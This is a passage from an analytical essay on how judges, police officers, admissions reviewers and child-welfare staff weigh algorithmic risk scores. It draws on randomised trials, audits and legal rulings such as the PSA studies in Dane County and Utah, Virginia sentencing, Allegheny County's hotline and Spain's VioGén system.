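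The label had no significant effect on participants' stated chance of sending the boy to a residential facility after he tested positive for marijuana. That chance was significantly associated with their own estimates, rising by about two points for each extra ten points. However, it averaged only 10.5 percent, so the label had little room to affect it. A more serious violation would have been a better test of the label's effect.

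Kent and colleagues see advantages in replacing labels with probabilities, partly because an officer can then treat people at 29 and 30 percent alike even if a cut-off falls between them. They also warn that probabilities are harder to interpret and that officers without training may invent their own cut-offs, such as treating anything above 70 percent as "high". The evidence supports giving the percentage along with the group, outcome and period it refers to, but it doesn't show that officials will then agree on how to respond to a 30 percent risk.

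### Showing that a score is uncertain

A tool could also display its uncertainty. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, gave 298 American judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers a hypothetical case. Some saw a single probability of 30, 40 or 50 percent, and others a range of 30 to 50 percent. The presentation did not affect their release decisions. Participants either interpreted the figure subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk.

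For a judge who must decide immediately, a range centred on 40 percent usually justifies the same decision as a flat 40 percent, so making the same decision does not show that they were wrong to ignore the uncertainty. The range should matter more when the judge can gather information first. A risk of "30 to 50 percent" is a better reason to order an interview than "40 percent", because the interview might settle which side of the threshold the defendant is on. A study that counted requests for more information might have found an effect that release decisions could not reveal.

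The largest experiment with working professionals, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), took place in university admissions. It uses "uncertainty" to mean that two equally defensible models can disagree about the same person. Reviewers saw one score, from a model the researchers chose at random, and were not shown whether the other model disagreed.

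The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Two models estimated each applicant's chance of admission from past decisions, one trained on a single year's applicants and the other on two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73 percent of applicants different scores on the 1-to-10 scale that reviewers saw. For those 14,305 applicants, chance determined whether the reviewer saw the higher or the lower score.

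Seeing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0 to 4.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21; 95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 1.1 points). Lee and colleagues describe decisions as largely unaffected by the choice of model. That is fair in absolute terms, but the experiment can't rule out an increase of 1.1 points, which would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter when only 4 percent get in.

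Larger disagreements did not produce a steady increase in the effect. Where the first model's score was three steps higher, reviewers admitted 5.3 percent of applicants when they saw that score and 1.6 percent when they saw the lower one. Where it was five steps higher, the rates were reversed, at 0.9 and 4.8 percent. (The published table gives these effects the opposite signs, but they are erratic either way.)

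Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall result. Reviewers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it weight but discounted modest differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The admissions study applies to policing only in part. It shows that experienced people with a full file need not follow a score mechanically, even when a growing number of applications leaves them short of time. But the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and did not use a cut-off to make decisions. In Durham, the label was meant to determine who could join Checkpoint. The admissions score also predicted the office's own decision, so a reviewer who had read the essays and references already had better evidence than the model. A custody officer trying to predict what a suspect will do over the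 next two years doesn't have that advantage.

### Changing the order of work

Agencies can change the procedure without changing the score, for example by having officials record their own forecast before they see the tool's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, and it also creates the record needed to measure how much officials rely on the tool. The two randomised comparisons described earlier had mixed results. Recording a forecast first improved predictions in Green and Chen's study but not in Fogliato and colleagues'.

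Answering first could encourage double counting, because an officer who has already weighed a long record may then treat the label as new evidence. A form could ask him which relevant facts the tool had that he had not considered, and which facts he knows that the tool lacked.

A second option is to delay the output, so that people start thinking before they have an answer to accept. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 online participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to wait for its suggestion, some had to answer first, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Unlike a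 risk forecast, the ingredient task had right answers, and the delay might be impractical in a bail court that gets through a case in a few minutes.

Requiring written reasons for overrides is meant to address the opposite problem, that officials may reject a sound score on a hunch. Kent and colleagues recommend that officers document and explicitly justify each override. They cite no trial of this requirement, but they do cite evidence that overrides need some restraint. Guay and Parent (2018) found that clinicians' overrides appeared to make a tool's forecasts less accurate overall, though overrides that raised the risk level were more accurate than those that lowered it.

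The experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy can be lost when people are free to override a program. Volunteers with jury experience still disagreed with the program in 1,168 cases after seeing its prediction. If the program was right about 68 percent of the time and the volunteers were right 61.6 percent of the time, the volunteers must have been right in only about 36 percent of those disagreements. Officials with a full file might do better, but if both kinds of error are equally bad, they would have to be right in half of their disagreements to do as well as the program.

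People may also fail to override an algorithm when an override would help most. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. According to the paper's title, adding a human increased "uptake" but decreased accuracy.

If officers must give reasons only when they depart from the score, a tired officer can avoid paperwork by agreeing with it, which is the habit that human review is supposed to prevent. Asking for a sentence of explanation either way would remove that incentive, although officers might soon learn to paste in the same sentence each time.

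Training is the most popular remedy but has the least evidence behind it. It is meant to correct misreadings such as treating a group's rate as an individual prediction. Rodriguez and colleagues and Kent and colleagues both call for more training, but neither tested it. The most relevant result, from 2000, is discouraging because instruction did not remove clinicians' sensitivity to the answer scale. Other studies cited in *'He seems odd'* found that when mock jurors were encouraged to think analytically, testimony based on a statistical tool influenced them more than testimony based on clinical judgement. Good training might therefore increase the weight people give to scores, which would be an improvement where they had been neglecting an accurate tool.

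### What the law asks of the person in charge

Courts and legislatures have relied mainly on warnings and human review. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whom COMPAS had rated a high risk. He argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the developer of COMPAS kept its method secret and partly because the score rested on data about groups. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

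The court required any presentence report containing a COMPAS score to include five written warnings. The report must state that the company has kept the scoring method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. It must also state that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that COMPAS's developers did not design it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in force in Wisconsin, though it does not bind other states.

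The warning about groups states the distinction between a forecast and an individual prediction almost exactly. It may stop a judge from reading "high risk" as "he will reoffend", but it could also lead her to disregard a well-tested forecast in favour of a hunch that is also based on how groups behave. The other warnings give reasons to doubt a score without indicating how large the error might be. A judge who reads that a tool may overestimate the risk of minority defendants cannot tell how much to lower a particular defendant's score, or whether it is affected. Figures showing how closely the tool's forecasts match local outcomes would be more useful.

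Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. It also generally does not cover tools that only map where crime is likely.

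The ban's scope therefore depends largely on the word "solely". Police tools that assess the risk of offending on a wider basis than profiling alone remain legal, and the Act classes them as "high-risk" systems. Calling the output a "forecast" would not exempt a tool from the ban, since the text covers assessing a risk as well as predicting one.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias. The article names automation bias but does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. Under the 2024 text, these duties generally start on 2 August 2026, but public authorities have until August 2030 for many systems already in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date for tools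 of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest, so an agency needs to check the current timetable before relying on Article 14. The article does not bind police in Britain or courts in the United States.

Green objects to the whole approach. Some of the 41 policies he examined restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing and others require "meaningful" human review, but in his view all of them rely on supervisors being able to spot and correct bad outputs. If people can't do that reliably, he argues, the rules make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security about flawed tools and letting agencies and vendors blame the lower-level official who approved the result. A custody officer who accepted a wrong "high" label, for example, would be held responsible for an error she couldn't have detected from the information on the screen.

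He proposes requiring an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it and to show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

Others think that oversight can work if agencies design it properly. Kent and colleagues would let officers override the tool only because of facts it lacks, and would have a committee track how often they do so and in which direction. Lee and colleagues cite a trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University in which about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge that the algorithm lacked. This suggests that staff can contribute knowledge of their own, but it doesn't establish that they would catch the algorithm's mistakes. Lee and colleagues also caution against reading their admissions result as an endorsement of human oversight.

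Green would accept human oversight that an agency had shown to work, so the two sides are closer than they look. They disagree about what should happen while that evidence is missing. For decisions about custody, his answer seems safer, because the procedures with laboratory support have produced uneven gains and training, the most widely recommended one, has hardly been tested. The design of the admissions experiment could be used to collect better evidence. A police force choosing between two equally accurate versions of its tool could randomly vary which one officers saw and measure how far their decisions followed the label. No suspect would be given a score from a model known to be worse.

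## What judges and child-welfare staff did with real scores

Two American trials randomised whether a judge saw a risk score before ruling on a real defendant. Both used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the checklist that gave Daniel his score of 5. Other researchers have studied sentencing in Virginia, bail in an American city, and a child-abuse hotline where a software fault put wrong scores on the screen. Their findings are the strongest evidence against the view that officials generally give scores too much weight.

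### The Dane County trial

The first trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. As Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Only in even-numbered cases did the judge receive a printout with the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation from a local formula. Prosecutors could not see the numbers in advance, so they could not steer a case into either group. Only one judge took part, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*.

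In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court.

The interim results cover 1,891 first arrests, each followed for 12 months. The judge gave signature bonds in 74.8 percent of cases without the printout and 74.4 percent with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

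The counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 70 percent of the time without having seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70 percent as the rate at which judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation. The percentages below come from the 2024 paper's counts.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
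|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The printout therefore raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Without the printout, the judge would have disagreed in 30.1 percent of cases, so it removed about 19 percent of the disagreements. Reliance, meaning how often the judge switched to the recommendation after initially disagreeing, was probably about the same, or somewhat higher if the printout also moved some decisions away from the recommendation. That is close to the 23 percent in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' online experiment, although the margin of error here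 runs from about 6 to 32 percent.

The table also shows why the average barely moved. The judge became stricter when the recommendation was strict and more lenient when it was lenient, and the two shifts cancelled out. Opposite shifts for men and women may also have offset each other. Cash bail fell from 20.9 to 16.2 percent of women's cases and rose from 26.4 to 28.2 percent of men's. Imai and colleagues call their evidence only suggestive, and with 400 women in the data, the difference could easily be due to chance.

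Whether the printout improved the decisions is harder to establish. The judge can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble, or demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups. Because chance formed them, about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of those people actually received one in one group, that group must contain fewer errors of the second kind. This gives

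change in error rate = change in (signature bond, trouble) − change in (signature bond, no trouble)

where each term is a share of all cases. With the printout, the share of defendants who received a signature bond and had a new arrest fell by 1.1 points, and the share who received one and had no new arrest rose by 0.7 points. The error rate therefore fell by about 1.7 points (the two parts are rounded). The same sum gives a rise of 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2.0 for violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors.

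Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as reasonably powered, meaning large enough to detect an effect. It could rule out a dramatic change in the judge's decisions, but the margin of error for new arrests, calculated from the published counts, is about seven points in either direction. The trial could therefore have missed an improvement or deterioration that a court would care about.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that a court that automatically followed every recommendation would have made more errors than the judge did and demanded cash unnecessarily more often. The difference in errors was significant for missed court dates and violent arrests. By that standard, the judge was right to resist many of the recommendations. The judge may have accepted the forecasts and disagreed only with the local formula about how much risk calls for cash bail.

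### Paper files in Utah

The second trial, described in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges held no hearing and worked online from the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for about half the defendants, chosen at random, the PSA. If people rely more on a score when they have little other information, these judges should have done so.

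Judges in Utah were much harsher than the recommendations, unlike the judge in Wisconsin, who had been more lenient than the recommendations there. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended for release without bail, judges released 20 percent when they could not see the recommendation and 28 percent when they could. They still demanded cash from the other 72 percent. When the PSA did not recommend release, judges released about 15 percent of defendants whether or not they saw it. Overall, judges agreed with the recommendations in about 42 percent of cases when they could not see them and 48 percent when they could. This increase is nearly the same as in Dane County, and is unlikely to be due to chance given the large number of cases.

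These judges gave the recommendations some weight but did not defer to them. They may even have given them too little weight, depending on whether the additional releases were good decisions. *Triage Score* argues that a risk score alone cannot settle this, because it estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but not whether bail would change the outcome. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and others would be arrested again in either case. Bail would prevent a new arrest for some people and may lead to one for others, perhaps because they could not pay and lost their jobs while in jail.

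Two defendants with the same 45 percent risk could therefore call for different decisions, because they have the same p in the earlier rule for when to act but different values of H, the harm that acting avoids. The researchers compared decisions made with and without the PSA. The more harm they assumed bail itself causes, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked, because those decisions were more lenient.

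### Cut-offs and political cover

In Virginia, risk scores clearly affected sentences. The state added risk assessment to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just below a cut-off with those just above it. The two groups had almost the same risk, so any jump in sentences at the cut-off must have come from the change in the recommendation.

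The guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for nonviolent offenders who scored below the cut-off. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders had a separate cut-off, above which the guidelines allowed longer sentences. Those just above it received sentences 34 percent longer than those just below.

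A one-point difference in score is hardly enough evidence about an offender to justify a 23 percent difference in sentence. These judges gave the label more weight than the forecast behind it deserved. But they may also have followed the label because the guidelines expressed state policy, and a judge might defer to policy without believing that the two offenders differed much in risk.

Judges often departed from the recommendations. They diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the guidelines recommended for diversion, and they were often lenient with young defendants. Young people had high scores because age is one of the best predictors of offending, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for lighter sentences. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants,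 and that the relative increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to offend again and still think that someone so young deserves less punishment. A lighter sentence given for that reason isn't algorithm aversion, though it might look that way to someone who considers only the forecasts.

The tool shifted prison and jail time among nonviolent offenders without changing how many were incarcerated, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Racial disparities did not detectably change across the state, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. In those courts, Black defendants had higher scores on average and received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score. The version of the study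 published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

Surprisingly, sentences for sex offenders fell overall, even though the new guidelines allowed only longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges had less to fear politically from leniency when they could point to a low official score. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended.

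In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright reached a similar conclusion about bail, using a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation lessens the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If that is right, a score can influence a decision even when the judge learns nothing from it about the defendant.

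The same incentive can push judges towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm's accuracy did not change with the election, so it cannot explain why judges gave the recommendations more weight for a few weeks or months.

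### Which overrides helped

Judges who override an algorithm may have information it lacks, or they may be making a mistake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) used bail decisions in an American city to try to distinguish the two. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than choosing cases at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

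To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers collected details from the case files that the algorithm had not used. Better and weaker judges had both used such information, but only the better judges had picked out useful details. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

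This is good evidence that most of these judges gave the algorithm too little weight when they overrode it, but it cannot show whether they gave it too much weight when they agreed with it. The study covered 62 judges, so the successful group was only about six people, and the evidence on why they succeeded is tentative.

The results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where following the tool automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone. The courts and the recommendations were different, which may be enough to explain the conflict. The Dane County judge may also have resembled the successful 10 percent. The trial there included only one judge, so it cannot show whether that judge is typical.

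### A tool that Pennsylvania judges barely noticed

Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 people who worked in or around the state's criminal courts, including 15 judges from five counties. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it changing a decision they made. The state sentencing commission's figures also showed no effect.

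The judges had never been shown a score, so this is less clearly an extreme case of algorithm aversion than it first appears. After years of public protest, much of it about racial bias, the commission had removed the score and its accompanying chart, leaving only a small box on the sentencing form. The box read "Additional Information" if the defendant was either low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" was meant to prompt the judge to order a background report, but judges already had settled habits about when to order one.

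Many judges did not know where to find the box. One had wondered whether the recommendation would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert". Another could not believe that the county was using such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's plans to train judges.

Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. About half the judges worried that a formula would overlook the defendant's humanity, but most supported using data in sentencing. Some were enthusiastic about a more detailed risk assessment their county already used. Pruss therefore blames the way the state designed and introduced the tool more than the judges' attitudes to technology.

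Judges probably used the tool even less than the interviews suggest, because only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and they were likely the more interested ones. The interviews are still weak evidence about how judges weigh a forecast. The label "Additional Information" covers both the safest and the most dangerous defendants, so a judge who reads it does not learn the risk and cannot give it too much or too little weight.

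### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

None of these studies tests whether officials notice when a score is wrong. Deliberately giving officials false scores about real children would be unethical, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave officials there false scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the consequences in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

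When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, staff at the county's hotline decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that draws on administrative records about the family, such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal justice involvement. It estimates each child's chance of another report and of removal from home. Staff see the highest score for any child in the case, from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

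The tool changed which families staff investigated, though they still investigated about 45 percent of reports overall. For cases with a removal score of at least 18, the rate rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards, while staff investigated fewer of the low-scoring cases. The researchers worked out what the scores would have been for the earlier period.

The county later discovered that some of the data used to calculate the scores had been wrong. Often, a database query had returned zero for a family that did have a relevant history. Most of the resulting score errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the "mandatory" label. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on screen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding cases in which the law already required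 an investigation.

For displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated cases at very different rates depending on whether the score was correct. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated cases with the same score at the same rate.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Staff sent an investigator | Agency then offered services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
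| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

The last column gives the share of investigated families for whom the agency opened a case. Families with understated scores were much more likely to receive services, which suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. When a case should have carried the "mandatory" label but its displayed score was more than 12 points too low, staff still investigated at about the same rate. They avoided many of the omission errors that students made in Skitka and colleagues' cockpit experiment.

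Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with the "mandatory" label and 57 percent of those that had the label by mistake, so they were more likely to reject a wrong label than a right one. Some of the mislabelled families may have needed a visit anyway, and many probably had correct scores close to the cut-off. Still, 57 percent is higher than the overall investigation rate of 45 percent, so the wrong label may have led to some unnecessary investigations. Below the highest scores, the researchers found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

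Staff could correct for a faulty score without noticing the fault. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records in a separate system that showed the right facts. If they gave those facts proper weight, they would often reach the right decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these staff had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. New employees who had always worked with a score might be less practised at reading the records themselves.

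In the hotline study, the score was wrong because the computer had the wrong inputs, and staff could see the right ones, much as the students could see the accurate gauges. The study shows that experienced staff can make up for this kind of error, but not that they can tell which of 100 correctly scored families will come to harm.

In other settings, officials have followed wrong recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland courts, where human errors produced inconsistent sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The hotline staff's response also depended on the direction of the error, but they resisted scores that were mistakenly too low.

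### The verdict that judges do not over-rely

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and concluded that the evidence does not suggest that officials rely too much on risk tools or that judges treat them as mental shortcuts. They point to the null result in Dane County, frequent overrides and the declining use of scores in Virginia, which they think should calm fears of automation bias. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in which risk tools were associated with what they call small reductions in incarceration. The pooled odds ratio was 0.63, which would lower an incarceration rate of 50 percent to about 39 percent. That effect would be substantial if reliable, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

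The evidence supports their conclusion well as a reply to the fear that judges approve whatever the computer recommends. The Utah judges rejected most recommendations for release, and the Virginia judges rejected more than half of those for diversion. The evidence is much weaker on whether judges give scores the right weight when the scores do change their minds.

Judges may place a good deal of misplaced trust in a score even when a study finds no effect on their errors. Imagine that a score changes ten of a judge's 100 decisions, correcting five mistakes and causing five new ones. Her error rate stays the same, although she followed the score in five cases where she should have kept her own view. The best estimate for Dane County is that the printout changed at least 5.6 percent of decisions, or about 53 of the 948. Nobody can tell which of those changes were improvements, and the overall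 figures would look much the same if half of them were mistakes.

Frequent overrides are also inconclusive, because a judge can override too often in some cases and too rarely in others. The judges who followed detention recommendations just before an election seem to have done both at different times. Declining use in Virginia is evidence against the idea that people become steadily more dependent on a tool, but it comes from only one state, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more research that follows judges over time.

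Raji and Liu raise a problem with trials that randomise by case. Researchers usually assume that seeing a score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next, but people like to be consistent. A judge who sees scores for only half of her cases may ignore them all to treat every defendant alike. Or she may work out what the tool tends to recommend and apply it to defendants whose scores she cannot see. Either habit would make her decisions with and without scores more similar and hide some of the score's influence.

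In one of their models, a judge's reliance depends on how often she has seen a score before:

J = b + f(share of earlier cases with a score)

J is the chance that the judge switches to the tool's recommendation when she disagrees with it, b is her starting level, and f increases with the share of cases that have scores. In the simplest version, she never switches below a threshold share and always switches above it. If that threshold were 60 percent (an invented figure), a trial that showed scores in half of the cases would find almost no reliance, but she would follow the tool every time once the court adopted it for every case.

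The bias could also go in the opposite direction. In two further models, a judge becomes less responsive after seeing many "high risk" results or many mistakes. Using the tool for every case would give her more of both, so she might rely on it less than she had during the trial. The models do not establish that the Dane County judge behaved in any of these ways. A better trial would need many judges, with some assigned to see scores in a quarter of their cases, others in half and others in all. The Utah trial kept each defendant in the same group for every arrest, but judges still saw scores for only some defendants, so it could have had the same bias.

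The evidence for this conclusion also comes from a narrow range of places and tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature exhaustively, and almost all of the good studies they found come from American courts. Judges there have unusual freedom to ignore advice, and some value that freedom highly. One Pennsylvania judge told Pruss within seconds of the interview starting that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". A police officer or benefits caseworker who has to explain to a manager each decision that departs from a score may respond to the same score differently.

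## Police tools in use: override counts, audits and interviews

Police in Spain have far less room to ignore a score than American judges do. They use VioGén, a national system for cases in which a man has attacked or threatened his current or former partner. By most accounts, they keep the risk level it calculates about 95 percent of the time, whereas the Utah judges rejected most of the release recommendations they saw. The 95 percent figure is old and is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, although critics often cite it as proof that officers let the system decide for them.

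### From a questionnaire to a patrol

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and it covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports her partner, an officer completes a form called the VPR, marking each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a ministry book from about 2018, lists the 39 indicators of the 2016 version. They cover the violence itself, the man's behaviour and record, the woman's circumstances (such as whether she is pregnant or depends on him for money) and whether she thinks he could kill her. A 2019 version has 35 indicators and a second calculation for the risk of homicide.

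The software multiplies each indicator by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the cut-offs for the 2016 version. A total up to 9.353 meant "negligible" risk, and anything above 45.284 meant "extreme". The designers wanted few dangerous cases at the lowest level and most of the serious ones at "medium" or above. They also wanted the number of cases at each level to suit the resources available for protection.

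Each level comes with compulsory police measures. The table shows the main ones under the 2016 rules. It also shows the current deadlines for reassessing a case, taken from the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the protocol that took effect in June 2025.

| Level | Main police measures (2016 rules) | Next assessment due (2025 rules) |
|---|---|---|
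| Negligible | Information on rights, advice on self-protection | Level abolished |
| Low | A 24-hour contact number, occasional phone calls, a warning to the man that she has police protection | 60 days, or 90 without a court order |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace, an escort to court if needed | 30 days |
| High | Frequent patrols, advice to move to a refuge or a relative's home, a request for electronic tracking of the man | 7 days |
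| Extreme | Constant protection for her, close monitoring of him | 72 hours |

"Low" here means low compared with other women who have gone to the police. According to ministry figures in a 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, about 8 percent of women at negligible risk and 14 percent of those at low risk reported being harmed again. A woman who hears "negligible" could easily think that the man she reported will leave her alone. The ministry abolished the "negligible" level in 2025, partly because the name did not fit cases in which women later suffered attacks, some of them serious.

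The official guidance correctly distinguishes a forecast from an individual prediction. According to the ministry's book, an assessment cannot show whether a particular person will commit a violent act. Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), a manual for officers, describes the result as a probability for a limited time and context, meant to help a professional decide.

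### Where the 95 percent comes from

The ministry's book puts officers' agreement with the automatic result at around 95 percent and cites a 2014 work by Zurita. Eticas cites the same work. Catanzaro (2020), in *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, attributes the figure to "a 2014 study", apparently Zurita's. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, uses the figure to argue that VioGén's recommendations are really concealed decisions, but credits it to Eticas, which makes a count from 2014 or earlier look like the finding of a 2022 audit.

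Officials also gave the New York Times a figure of about 95 percent in 2024, though they may have been repeating the old number rather than reporting a new count. None of these accounts breaks the figure down by year, risk level or the direction of the changes.

The ministry has since replaced the form more than once, and the rule on changing a level appears to have changed too. The ministry's book describes a screen where officers say whether they agree with the result and, if they don't, choose the level they think right and explain why. It mentions no ban on choosing a lower level. By 2022, according to Eticas, officers could only raise the level, and the 2025 protocol also allows only increases. If officers in 2014 could move a level in either direction, their 95 percent is not directly comparable with the same figure today.

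### What an override count leaves out

Suppose two officers each handle 100 cases under the current rule. The first would have chosen the same level as VioGén in 80 cases, a higher one in five and a lower one in 15. She raises the five, but the rule doesn't let her lower the 15. The second would have chosen the same level in 75 cases and a higher one in 25, but he raises only five and accepts VioGén's level in the other 20. Both officers' records show 95 percent agreement, even though he chose to defer in 20 of the 25 cases where he disagreed and she deferred only when the rule required it.

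The protocol also lets officers raise a level only because of signs that the form's indicators do not capture. Kent and colleagues recommend a similar limit for overrides generally. Since the form already covers most of what an officer is likely to learn in an interview, a force that followed the rule perfectly might well record few overrides.

Override counts miss some disagreement. The officer who receives the score also enters the answers that produce it, and can redo the form as often as necessary within 72 hours, before sending the file to court. Only the last version stands. Redoing the form is meant to replace "don't know" answers with facts, but an officer who thinks "low" is wrong could also reconsider a doubtful answer about jealousy or threats. If the level then rises, the officer appears in the record to have agreed with the software. Nobody seems to have measured how often this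 happens. The protocol also lets officers leave the level at "low" and add protective measures of their own.

Even a 5 percent rate means many changes in a system of this size. Police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, and if the rate had held throughout, they would have changed over 350,000 of them. It would be more useful to know whether those changes were wise than how many there were. That would require comparing the rate of repeat violence among women whose risk level officers raised with the rate among similar women whose level they left unchanged.

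Thousands of officers could still be relying heavily on the score, like the second officer in the example. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told the Times that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. If officers recorded a risk level before seeing the score, the ministry could tell the two kinds of officer apart. The 95 percent figure doesn't distinguish them, so it is equally weak evidence for and against over-weighting.

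### An audit without access

Eticas asked the ministry for information in 2018 and later offered to audit VioGén confidentially and free of charge. The ministry never accepted, so Eticas audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived partner violence. They interviewed 31 women who had been through the system and surveyed seven lawyers.

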